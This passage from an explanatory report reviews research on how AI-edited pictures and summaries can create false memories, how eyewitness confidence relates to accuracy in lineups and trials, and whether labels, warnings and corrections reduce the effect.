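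A rough calculation shows how many of the errors on the ordinary test could have arisen without any damage to memory. In the first experiment, students got 68% of neutral items right. If those who had forgotten an object guessed, and half of their guesses were right, then students remembered the object in 36% of cases and had forgotten it in 64%. If they believed the false account whenever they had forgotten, and answered correctly whenever they remembered, they would get 36% of misled items right, compared with an actual 32%. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 48%, compared with an actual 43%.

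Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so almost the whole misinformation effect could have come from students who had already forgotten the object. But that would be true only if nearly all of those students accepted the false account. If some of them guessed instead, some students who remembered the hammer must have abandoned that memory.

The false account probably interfered with memory in some way, because misled students took longer on the modified test even when they answered correctly. Loftus and colleagues also cite experiments with other materials in which misled people did score lower on such a test.

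A modified test at MIT could have shown how well people still remembered the original pictures. If the edit turned day into night, for example, the researchers could have asked whether the original showed day or dawn. If people who saw the edit chose day as often as the control group did, they would probably still have the original memory, even if they had earlier said the picture showed night.

A confidence rating can't show whether a person remembers an event, because people can be certain that something happened without remembering it. Loftus and colleagues discuss an example from Zaragoza and Jonathan Koshmider in which a witness forgets a stop sign, reads a report that mentions a yield sign, and confidently testifies that they saw a yield sign. The witness may only be assuming that the report is correct. Loftus and colleagues reply that fast, confident answers at least show that people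 believe the false detail, and ask how else anyone could tell when a person truly believes in a memory.

Later experiments separated belief from memory. In the balloon study that varied the order of words and pictures, some people reported no images or memories of the ride. Among these people, those who had read the description first believed more strongly that the ride had happened. Independent judges rated their belief at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who had seen the photograph first.

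People can also picture doing something that they no longer think they did. In *Creating non believed memories for recent autobiographical events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) used doctored videos to give people false memories of performing actions, then told them which actions were fake. People's belief that they had performed those actions weakened, but some of the memory-like content remained.

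These experiments measured belief and memory separately. But the MIT participants gave only one confidence rating for each answer, so a 6 could come from someone who clearly pictured a stop sign in the original or from someone who had no memory of the original and trusted the second picture.

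## What confident errors do in courts and other decisions

Confidence helps people decide what to act on and what to check first. Detectives follow up the reports that seem solid, jurors decide which witnesses to believe, and people look things up when they feel unsure. A false memory can lead to an arrest or the wrong treatment if the person feels certain of it, but may have no effect if they doubt it. So two groups with equally inaccurate memories can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how confident they are.

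Suppose two groups of witnesses, North and South, each give a detective 100 reports. In each group, 30 reports are false and witnesses feel confident about 60. The groups differ only in which reports they feel confident about.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and true | 54 | 42 |
| Confident and false | 6 | 18 |
| Hesitant and true | 16 | 28 |
| Hesitant and false | 24 | 12 |

A detective who acts on every report makes 30 mistakes with either group. But one who acts only on confident reports makes 6 mistakes with North and 18 with South. In North, 10% of confident reports and 60% of hesitant ones are false, so hesitation is a useful warning. In South, 30% of both kinds are false, so choosing the 60 confident reports works no better than choosing 60 at random.

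A higher error rate can be less dangerous. If North gave ten more false reports, all hesitant, the detective who acts only on confident reports would still make just 6 mistakes.

The edited-video group at MIT was more like South, since by the earlier estimates its members were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. People also use confidence to decide which of their own memories to check. Someone who is certain that a street had a stop sign has no reason to look for the original photograph. Pataranutaporn said in Flam's column, which the Deccan Herald carried, that "people don't usually question their own memory".

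The example assumes that somebody sorts reports by confidence and that doing so is useful. Most of the evidence on both points comes from research on police lineups.

### Confidence at the first identification

In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that a witness's confidence in their first identification is a useful sign of whether they picked the right person, provided that the police run the lineup properly. For years, many psychologists had told courts that confidence revealed little about accuracy.

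One analysis combined 15 experiments that used the same confidence scale. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 97.1% of the time when they were 90% to 100% confident, and 63.7% of the time when they were 0% to 20% confident. The figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, because the police would know at once that they were wrong.

A proper lineup follows five rules. It contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers. The officer running it doesn't know which person is the suspect, warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, and records the witness's confidence immediately after an identification.

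Accuracy is harder to measure in real cases because nobody knows for certain who is guilty, but it can be estimated from how often witnesses pick fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. In a study of 348 lineups run by the Houston police in 2013, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so about three of these witnesses probably picked an innocent suspect. That leaves about 69 correct identifications out of 72, or 96%. For witnesses with low confidence, the estimate from a statistical model was around 50%.

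These percentages also depend on how often the police put the culprit in the lineup. In most of the experiments, half of the lineups contained the culprit, but the same model gave an estimate of only 35% for Houston. When Wixted and Wells applied the Houston rate to data from one laboratory experiment, accuracy was about 90% for confident witnesses and 63% for hesitant ones.

Confidence is a much worse guide to accuracy when the suspect stands out. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right every time with fair lineups but only 80% of the time with biased ones. In another, researchers created the "innocent suspect" by editing a photograph of the culprit in Photoshop, changing the hair color, skin tone, nose and face shape. Only about 70% of the confident identifications of a suspect were correct. Although the editing changed the test rather than the witnesses'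 memories, the result fits Roediger and DeSoto's finding that people make confident errors about things that closely resemble what they have seen.

Wixted and Wells reviewed only studies of recognizing faces and deliberately left out memory for details, which the MIT questions tested. They also consider confidence reliable only on a first test, before anything has contaminated the witness's memory. The MIT participants saw the edited pictures before anyone asked them about the originals, so their first confidence ratings didn't meet that condition.

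In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) warn that the same thing can happen to real witnesses. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a store clerk, who later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a different assault and decides he is the attacker. The clerk then confidently picks him out of a lineup. This counts as a first identification, but the clerk may be recognizing the newspaper photograph. An AI-edited picture that circulates online before police interview anyone could mislead witnesses in a similar way, and a rule to trust only the first statement wouldn't prevent the error.

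Berkowitz and colleagues also doubt that high confidence is as reliable as the averages suggest. In research they cite, people who are poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Three commentators on the 2017 review were more optimistic, arguing that confidence can still be informative when the police break some of the rules, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. Both sides agree that a hesitant first identification is a warning sign and that confidence in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy.

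### How feedback makes mistaken witnesses sure

A witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because of what witnesses learn after the lineup. In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield had people watch a crime and then pick the culprit from a lineup that didn't contain him, so every choice was wrong. They told some people "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Then they asked everyone how confident they had been when they chose.

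People who were praised remembered being more confident than those who received no feedback. They also remembered getting a better view of the culprit and paying more attention, although the feedback came after they had finished watching. Wixted and Wells note that most people said the feedback hadn't influenced their answer about confidence, but that these people were influenced just as much as the rest.

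The effect doesn't wear off quickly. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman repeated the experiment with 253 students who had watched a video of a man planting a bomb on a roof. Praise distorted the students' memories about equally whether it came immediately or two days later, and whether the researchers asked about confidence immediately or after two days. Wright and Skagerberg also found the effect in 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom, which they reported in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*.

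Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports combined results from 20 studies with more than 7,000 participants. Among mistaken witnesses, 29% of those who received confirming feedback said they had been at least 80% confident, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback.

This is close to a real version of North and South. Feedback couldn't change the number of errors, because the witnesses had already chosen, but it made highly confident errors nearly five times as common. Feedback also raises confidence less in accurate witnesses than in mistaken ones, so confidence becomes a worse way to tell them apart.

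These lineup studies are much better evidence that praise inflates confidence than the experiment with the flattering police chatbot, where the reported rise in confidence is doubtful.

### DNA exonerations and the Titus case

In *Judges and Wrongful Convictions*, the law professor Garrett reports on the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after their conviction. Eyewitnesses had misidentified 190 of them, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of these cases. Nearly all the witnesses in those trials were certain in court. In 125 of the trials (78%), there was evidence that the police had influenced the identification, for example with remarks about whom to choose.

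One of the 250 was McKinley Cromedy. A student who had been raped by a stranger looked through thousands of police photographs, including one of Cromedy, and didn't pick him. Almost eight months later, she saw him crossing a street and called the police, who showed him to her through one-way glass, with no one else to choose from. At the trial, she said she was "absolutely sure". The judge allowed the identification, partly because she was so certain. DNA tests later cleared Cromedy.

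Berkowitz and colleagues, who include both Garrett and Loftus, later found that such witnesses testified to having been unsure of their first identification in only 34 of the 161 trials in Garrett's research, or 21%. Writers often cite that research as proof that most were unsure at first. Garrett's own article encourages this reading by describing most of the witnesses as having been uncertain earlier and giving a figure of 57% (92 trials), which also includes people who had first identified someone else. In Berkowitz and colleagues' breakdown of that figure, the witness had at some point picked a filler, another suspect or nobody in 64 trials, and had claimed never to have seen the attacker's face in 15. Some trials had more than one of these problems, so the combined total was 91.

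The true number of unsure witnesses may be higher, since lawyers didn't always ask. This is hard to check now, because the police recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases. Witnesses at trial were also describing their earlier confidence from memory, and feedback distorts that kind of memory. When Jennifer Thompson first picked out Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, she hesitated for almost five minutes and said "I think this is the guy". She became sure after the police confirmed her choice, and in 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" from the start. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

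Exonerations show that a sincere and certain witness can send an innocent person to prison. They can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because they include only convictions that turned out to be mistaken.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues use the case of Steve Titus to explain why confidence worries them. A jury near Seattle convicted Titus of raping a 17-year-old hitchhiker in March 1981, according to the Seattle Weekly, or in 1980, according to Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The victim had picked his photograph with little confidence, but after suggestive procedures and further information from the police, she was much surer by the trial.

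The rest of the evidence should have raised doubts. According to Henderson's *Looking back at Titus case* in The Seattle Times, police described the rapist as 6 feet tall with shoulder-length hair, driving a royal-blue car with velvet seat covers. Titus was 5 feet 8 inches with medium-length hair, and his car was light blue with vinyl seats. According to Forejustice's *Wrongly Convicted Database Record*, a court dismissed the charges in June 1981, and another man later pleaded guilty to the rape. Titus died of a heart attack in 1985, aged 35, three weeks before his lawsuit over the case was due to begin.

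The victim hesitated when she first picked Titus, a sign that the case against him was weak. Her later certainty obscured that sign for the jury. The case illustrates the danger of growing confidence, but it involved no AI, so it doesn't show that edited pictures would make a witness more confident.

### How far jurors rely on confidence

Experiments suggest that jurors pay attention to a witness's confidence, so a confident error can do more harm in court than a hesitant one. Wells and colleagues cite three studies for the conclusion that confidence is the main factor in whether people believe an identification. The U.S. Supreme Court also told judges in the 1970s to consider a witness's certainty when deciding whether an identification is reliable.

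Jurors may believe witnesses too readily, no matter how confident the witnesses are. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus that Smalarz describes, 18% of mock jurors voted to convict on circumstantial evidence alone, and 72% did when there was also an eyewitness. When the defense proved that the eyewitness had poor eyesight and hadn't been wearing glasses, 68% still voted to convict.

In 2014, Smalarz and Wells tested whether praising eyewitnesses affects whether other people believe them. Participants watched a simulated crime and identified someone, rightly or wrongly, and some then received praise. The researchers filmed their testimony and asked other people to judge whether each witness was right. These evaluators believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no praise, but about 63% of both groups when they had.

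If half of all witnesses were mistaken, mistaken witnesses would make up about a third of those the evaluators believed without feedback, and half with feedback. Most of the extra harm would come from mistaken witnesses becoming more convincing.

The following year, Smalarz failed to replicate this finding with 162 evaluators, who could still tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones after feedback. In one part of the experiment, feedback made no significant difference to how many witnesses they believed. In the other two parts, where witnesses had answered questions on film before the feedback, it raised the share believed from 44% to about 60%, by similar amounts for accurate and mistaken witnesses. Two other studies had also found that feedback can make mistaken witnesses more believable, so there is reasonable evidence for that effect. There is weaker evidence that feedback stops listeners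 from telling who is right.

Evaluators in such experiments are usually students who watch a few short videos. Real jurors hear cross-examination, discuss the case with each other, and may receive instructions from a judge. New Jersey now tells jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy, and in 2005 Georgia's highest court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells object that a jury that ignores confidence will also ignore the hesitation that could have saved someone like Cotton. In the opening example, such a jury would make 30 mistakes with either group, but could have made only 6 with North if it had considered confidence.

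Hearing about the hesitation may not be enough to sway a jury, though. In the 34 trials where witnesses admitted they had been unsure at first, the defendants went to prison anyway. In BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable*, Garrett said the jury saw "a really confident and sympathetic eyewitness". But this evidence is one-sided, because exonerations don't include cases where the jury took the hesitation seriously and acquitted the defendant.

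### Whether AI-induced false memories persuade other people

Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that people will act on confident false memories and persuade others of them, but their experiment didn't test either claim. Participants answered questions on a web page. They made no decisions based on what they remembered, and nobody else heard their answers.

The researchers also write that their study showed how false material can inflate the confidence of a witness who was unsure at first. The study couldn't have shown this, because participants rated each memory only once, after seeing the second set of pictures.

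Researchers could test whether the extra confidence makes false memories more persuasive by combining the MIT procedure with that of Smalarz and Wells. They would film people describing the original pictures from memory, including a control group that had not seen the edited videos, and ask other people which descriptions they believed. If viewers believed false descriptions from both groups equally often, the extra confidence would make no practical difference, at least to strangers watching a video.

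People in the edited-video group might be more convincing because they can give more detail. Someone who has watched a clip of a military vehicle can describe its color and where it was going, which someone who only guesses that there was a vehicle can't do. Listeners may find that detail persuasive even if both people rate their confidence in the memory 5 out of 7.

### Checking AI-written records against memory

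Police officers and doctors increasingly work with records that AI has drafted, such as summaries of body-camera footage or notes on a patient's visit. Organizations usually rely on someone who was there to correct the draft. This works only if reading the draft doesn't change that person's memory of what happened. The Georgetown and Washington researchers, whose misleading summaries distorted people's memory of a traffic accident, warn in Neuroscience News that AI mistakes can alter the memories people need in order to notice those mistakes.

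Confidence matters here because a busy officer won't compare every sentence with the footage. Suppose that the 100 reports in the opening example are instead statements in AI drafts, and that the officer checks only the 40 that seem doubtful. The officer would find 24 of the 30 errors if their confidence worked as it did in North, but 12 if it worked as it did in South. If reading the draft makes its mistakes feel familiar, an officer who would have found 24 errors could find closer to 12.

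False summaries can distort memory, but everything else in this chain is inference. The participants in the summary experiment were not officers or doctors, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes. An officer correcting a draft may be more suspicious than someone reading it for information. Officers also know their own cases better than participants know a 25-second animation, although they may have attended several similar incidents that week.

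Mistakes in medical notes could be worse in one respect, because a doctor may reread the same mistake at every appointment. In Zaragoza and Mitchell's burglary experiment, repeated suggestions made people more confident in false details. But a patient can point out a mistake, for example by saying that the pain is in the other knee.

If an officer takes a detail from an AI report and later repeats it in court, a jury may also treat the report and the testimony as independent evidence, even though the officer's memory comes partly from the report.

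Officers could write down what they remember before they read the draft. That would preserve an account the AI system could not have influenced, as a first confidence statement does in a lineup, but it may not protect the memory itself. In a 1999 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, feedback had little effect on witnesses who had first spent three minutes thinking about their confidence and their view of the culprit. But in Smalarz's experiment, feedback still made witnesses more believable after they had answered such questions aloud, and showing evaluators the earlier answers didn't significantly improve their judgments.

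### Why the number of errors still matters

The effect of confidence is easy to overstate, especially for the MIT results. If someone acts only on confident answers, the number of mistakes they make is the number of errors multiplied by the share of those errors that people feel confident about. The edited-video group made about twice as many errors as the control group. Confidence would have increased the number of mistakes as much as the extra errors did only if that share had also doubled.

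The researchers published average confidence, not the share of errors that people made with confidence. That share seems unlikely to have doubled, since average confidence rose by less than one point on a seven-point scale and the true rise may be much smaller. If the share had risen from a half to two-thirds, for example, the number of confident errors would have increased about 2.7-fold, mostly because people made more errors.

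Hesitant errors also do harm, because people often act before they have better evidence. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 703 exonerations in the United States that involved a mistaken eyewitness. In 321 of them (46%), an eyewitness's memory first made the police suspect the innocent person, for example through a description or a report of having seen the person around before. Police may follow up a tip like this even if the witness is unsure, and can then build a case on it. The Titus case also began with a hesitant choice.

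Witnesses in court could be more cautious than the MIT participants, because they have sworn to tell the truth and know that someone may go to prison. A participant who clicks on 6 in an online experiment loses nothing by being wrong. But witnesses also go over their story many times before a trial, and Wixted and Wells cite evidence that preparing for cross-examination makes people more confident. The MIT data can't show which influence would be stronger.

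Most of the MIT questions were also about details that rarely decide a case by themselves, such as a smile, a stop sign or the time of day. An edited picture that led a witness to remember the wrong face would be much more dangerous, even if the witness felt no surer than the control group did about a bride's expression.

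## Whether labels, warnings and corrections help

### The label in the MIT experiment

The second set of pictures in the MIT experiment carried the label "AI-enhanced image", much like the notices some social media platforms now put on AI content. People who saw edited pictures still made more errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues take this as a sign that passive labels may not be enough, and they suggest labels that prompt people to think about whether a picture is accurate.

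The experiment can't show whether the label helped. The researchers write that they included it to investigate its effectiveness but that all four groups saw it, which left no unlabeled group for comparison. The edited-image group made 1.50 more errors than the control group, but that difference might have been twice as large, or the same, without the label.

People could also learn very little from the label. If the control group saw it too, it appeared on pictures that nobody had edited. Even in the edited groups, half of the labeled pictures had the same details as the originals, so people couldn't use the label to tell which ones to distrust. Neither the word "enhanced" nor the cover story about a filter indicated that anyone had added or removed details.

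To test the label, the researchers would have to show the same edited pictures to two groups, one with the label and one without. If the label prevented a third of the extra errors that edited stills would otherwise cause, the groups would differ by 0.75 errors. The researchers would need about 100 people in each group, twice as many as they had, to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

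### Other tests of AI labels

The EU's AI Act and a California law, both from 2024, require labels on some AI-generated media. Researchers have compared labeled and unlabeled AI content, but mostly to see whether labels change what people trust or support.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* compares labeled and unlabeled AI images, which the MIT team did not do. Its 1,494 participants read a call to action alone, with an AI-generated picture of a disaster, or with the same picture and a label saying that AI had created it. The researchers had already excluded 34 people, roughly 7% of the labeled group, who saw the label but still failed to identify the picture as AI-generated, so some people miss or disbelieve even a plain label.

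Even when people believe a label, it doesn't always change how persuasive they find the message. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports that 92% of participants believed the label identifying who had written a message, but the message was just as persuasive.

The closest test to the MIT situation is Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, which studied people who knew that a video might be fake. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the research, they ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, using deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offense. Many participants still relied on the confession when judging guilt, despite an explicit warning. However, participants were not asked to recall something they had seen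 before the fake, so the experiments don't show whether a warning protects memory.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether labeling AI-edited pictures affects people's memory of the originals or their confidence in it. The closest result on memory comes from the traffic-accident summaries, where naming AI as the writer made no significant difference.

### Warnings before and after false information

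Suppose someone sees a street without a stop sign, and later an edited picture that has one. A pre-warning comes before the edited picture and lets the person look at it with suspicion. A post-warning comes afterwards, usually just before the memory questions. By then the person has seen the sign, but they can still think harder about where they saw it. A correction identifies the false detail by telling the person that the original street had no stop sign. The MIT label was closest to a pre-warning, but it didn't mention errors.

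In 1982, Loftus and two colleagues warned people that an inexperienced police cadet had written a misleading report about a crime. The warning helped only when people heard it before reading the report. Later research has been more favorable to warnings given afterward. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that warnings given before or after misinformation both reduce its harm to memory.

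*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people immediately before a memory test. Eight of them allow a direct comparison of memory for the original details with and without a warning.

| Right answers about | No warning | Post-warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details that false information had targeted | 51.5% | 63.3% |
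| Other details | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 23.2 | 8.1 |

The warning raised accuracy by about 12 points where people had been misled. It may have lowered accuracy elsewhere by about three points, perhaps because some people began to doubt true details, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

Blank and Launay's headline figure is that warnings cut the misinformation effect to 43% of its usual size. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer without false information divided by the odds with it. The ratio fell from 3.40 to 1.47, which is 43% of 3.40. But an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect, so this calculation understates how much warnings helped. By the percentages in the table, about 35% of the effect remained.

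If a warning after exposure had worked equally well in the MIT study, the edited-video group would have made about 3.1 errors instead of 4.64. This is a rough guess, because misinformation experiments typically use a written account or a leading question, not a picture.

Blank and Launay also compared types of warning. In three studies, researchers explained that they had planted false details and why, and no significant misinformation effect remained. Police can't do this because they rarely know what false information a witness has come across. Warnings that false details were merely possible, which police could give, did not do significantly worse than more definite ones. Some of these comparisons rest on very few studies, and the results ranged from no benefit to complete protection.

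A warning just before a test can't restore a lost memory, so the improvement suggests that many misled people still had the original detail in memory and needed a reason to look for it. But on a test with two options, someone who learns that the screwdriver is suspect can choose the hammer without remembering it. Although few of the studies used such a test, the MIT questions would have had this problem. A participant warned about the edits could disagree that there was a stop sign just because they remembered the sign from the second picture.

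### Warnings and confidence

*Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (Spearing, Mah and colleagues, 2024) measured both memory errors and people's confidence in them. Both matter because a warning that reduced errors but left people equally sure of the remaining ones would solve only part of the problem. In two experiments with 422 people in total, participants received false information about a mock crime. Half then received general instructions about how memory works and where false details come from, with no hint of which details were false.

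The instructions improved accuracy modestly. On the misled items, people who received them were right about 64% of the time in the first experiment and 62% in the second, compared with 59% and 56% for people who did not. But the instructed group's confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy, and they were less overconfident when they gave the highest rating.

*Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reports a similar pattern after a warning, with less overconfidence at both medium and high confidence. These two studies are the most direct evidence that an interviewer can make confidence a more useful guide to accuracy again after someone has been exposed to misinformation. Neither study used AI material, but the same instructions would be easy to add to the MIT procedure.

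### Reversing false memories of childhood

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to undo memories of whole events, such as getting lost or being in a car accident, that participants' parents said had never happened. After three interviews, 27% of the participants whom the researchers had questioned gently had a false memory, compared with 56% of those they had pushed hard to remember.

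The researchers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that repeated questioning can create false memories. False memories fell to about 15% and 25%. Memories of true events were affected less. A year later, after the researchers had also told participants the truth, the rate of false memories was 5%.

A newer experiment did not get this result. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, asked students which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, they told each student about five events the student had supposedly confirmed, including one the student had denied, such as breaking something valuable in a shop. The next day, they trained about half of the students to tell apart things they had seen, heard and imagined. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the untrained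 group accepted the false event.

The two teams may have been working on different things. Most of the false reports in the Bücken experiment were beliefs, meaning that the students thought the event had happened but had no clear memory of it. Oeberst's techniques also seem to have reduced belief less than memory. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, note that about 60% of the people in the high-pressure group still accepted the event after the reminders. Thinking about where a memory came from gives a person reason to doubt a mental picture, but little reason to doubt a belief that a parent or their own earlier answers appear to confirm. The effect of an edited picture in someone's own photo library could be similarly hard to undo, because the picture looks like the person's own record.

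Telling people outright that an event was invented works much better on false beliefs than on false memories. Greene and colleagues debriefed 123 people from a repeat of the shopping-mall study, explaining that the researchers had made up the story. Before the debriefing, 13.8% said they remembered getting lost and another 52% believed it without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, only 7% still believed it. Memories faded more slowly, to 11% immediately after the debriefing and 6% three days later, and most people who still had the memory no longer believed it. People who had rated their false memory as clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep it. If AI videos leave more vivid memories than stills, those memories could be harder to correct, though nobody has tested this.

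### Corrections and confident errors

False information can still affect people's judgment after they accept a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the standard example, people read that arson caused a fire, then read a correction, and still blame arson when asked about the fire. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result with fake videos of politicians. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the damage faded within a week.

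In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than those made with low confidence, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the right answer whenever they were wrong, and tested them again later. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) reports that people corrected 87% of their high-confidence errors and 61% of their low-confidence errors. Those averages come from only 23 people, but other researchers have since found the same pattern, which is now called the hypercorrection effect.

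Surprise partly explains why confident mistakes are easier to correct. In the 2006 experiments, people listened for a tone while they read the right answer, and they missed the tone more often after a confident mistake, presumably because the answer had caught their attention. People also tend to make confident mistakes on subjects they know something about, where the right answer is easier to learn.

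The old error doesn't disappear, though. When participants had to write down three possible answers at the second test, their confident mistakes came to mind more often than their hesitant ones. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) found that when people had forgotten the correction after a week, they were more likely to repeat an error if they had originally been sure of it.

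*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, by Guo and colleagues, gives a less hopeful picture of strongly held errors. The researchers showed 212 people 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true ones with real photographs, all unlabeled. Average belief in the false headlines was 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it fell to 2.13 after participants read which headlines were false. A week later, they rated each headline again from memory, using 5 if they had no idea and 0 or 10 if they were sure.

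Realistic pictures made the false headlines more believable, but they did not make the corrections less effective or harder to remember. For each extra point of initial belief in a false headline, memory for the correction was 0.16 points worse a week later. People who found a correction more surprising didn't remember it any better.

This doesn't refute the hypercorrection effect. Believing a headline is different from being sure of one's own answer, and a notice that a headline is false doesn't give the right answer. But corrections outside the laboratory often don't give it either. The participants also rated the corrected headlines without the pictures, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a fake again would revive the belief.

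There are stronger reasons to doubt that hypercorrection would help with personal memories. It depends on feedback, which people don't get for most of what they remember. Without a photograph, for example, nobody can check whether a bride smiled at a particular moment. People also seldom check memories they are sure of, so the confident errors that feedback would correct most easily are the least likely to receive it.

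The person must also accept the feedback. Someone who gets a capital city wrong usually assumes the quiz is right, but someone who hears that a childhood event never happened can decide that the other person has forgotten it. In the debriefing study, four of the eight people who still believed the shopping-mall story thought their relative was mistaken. If the only surviving picture is edited, checking it will confirm the error.

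### Measures that the evidence supports

Warning people when they answer questions has the best support. An interviewer can ask a witness whether they have seen pictures, clips or AI summaries of the event, explain that these may contain errors, and ask for only what the witness remembers from the event itself. The interviewer can do this without knowing whether any of that material is false. Dozens of experiments suggest that such a warning would reduce errors. Thinner evidence suggests that it would also make confidence more reliable.

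Good evidence, mainly from lineup research on first statements, also supports recording what a person remembers, and how sure they are, before they see any AI material. But recalling an event early can leave the memory more open to influence. In some experiments, false information influenced people more if they had taken a memory test before seeing it, an effect called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. The early record should therefore remain the main account, and nobody should assume that making it protects the witness from later influence.

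The case for keeping the original picture is mostly common sense, since no experiment seems to have tested whether it prevents false memories. An original doesn't help people who never look at it, but it is needed to make a specific correction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a filter that automatically removes bystanders from a photograph without saving the original, which could destroy the only evidence of who was at a crime scene.

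Originals would also allow better labels, because an editing app can compare the two versions and list what it changed, whereas police seldom know which details have misled a witness. A label such as "stop sign added" would be a correction rather than a vague warning. In a 1993 experiment that Blank and Launay describe, naming the false detail removed almost all of the misinformation effect, although specific warnings did not reliably work better across all the studies.

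The MIT researchers also want courtroom software and body-camera systems to detect AI-altered media. Detection could keep a fake out of evidence, but it would come too late for a witness who had already seen it online.

General labels like "AI-enhanced" have the weakest evidence for protecting memory, because their effect on it is almost untested. There are other reasons to use them, such as honesty about where a picture came from. A platform that wants to protect people's memories could test the labels cheaply by showing the same edited pictures with and without them, then asking people a few days later what the originals looked like and how sure they are.
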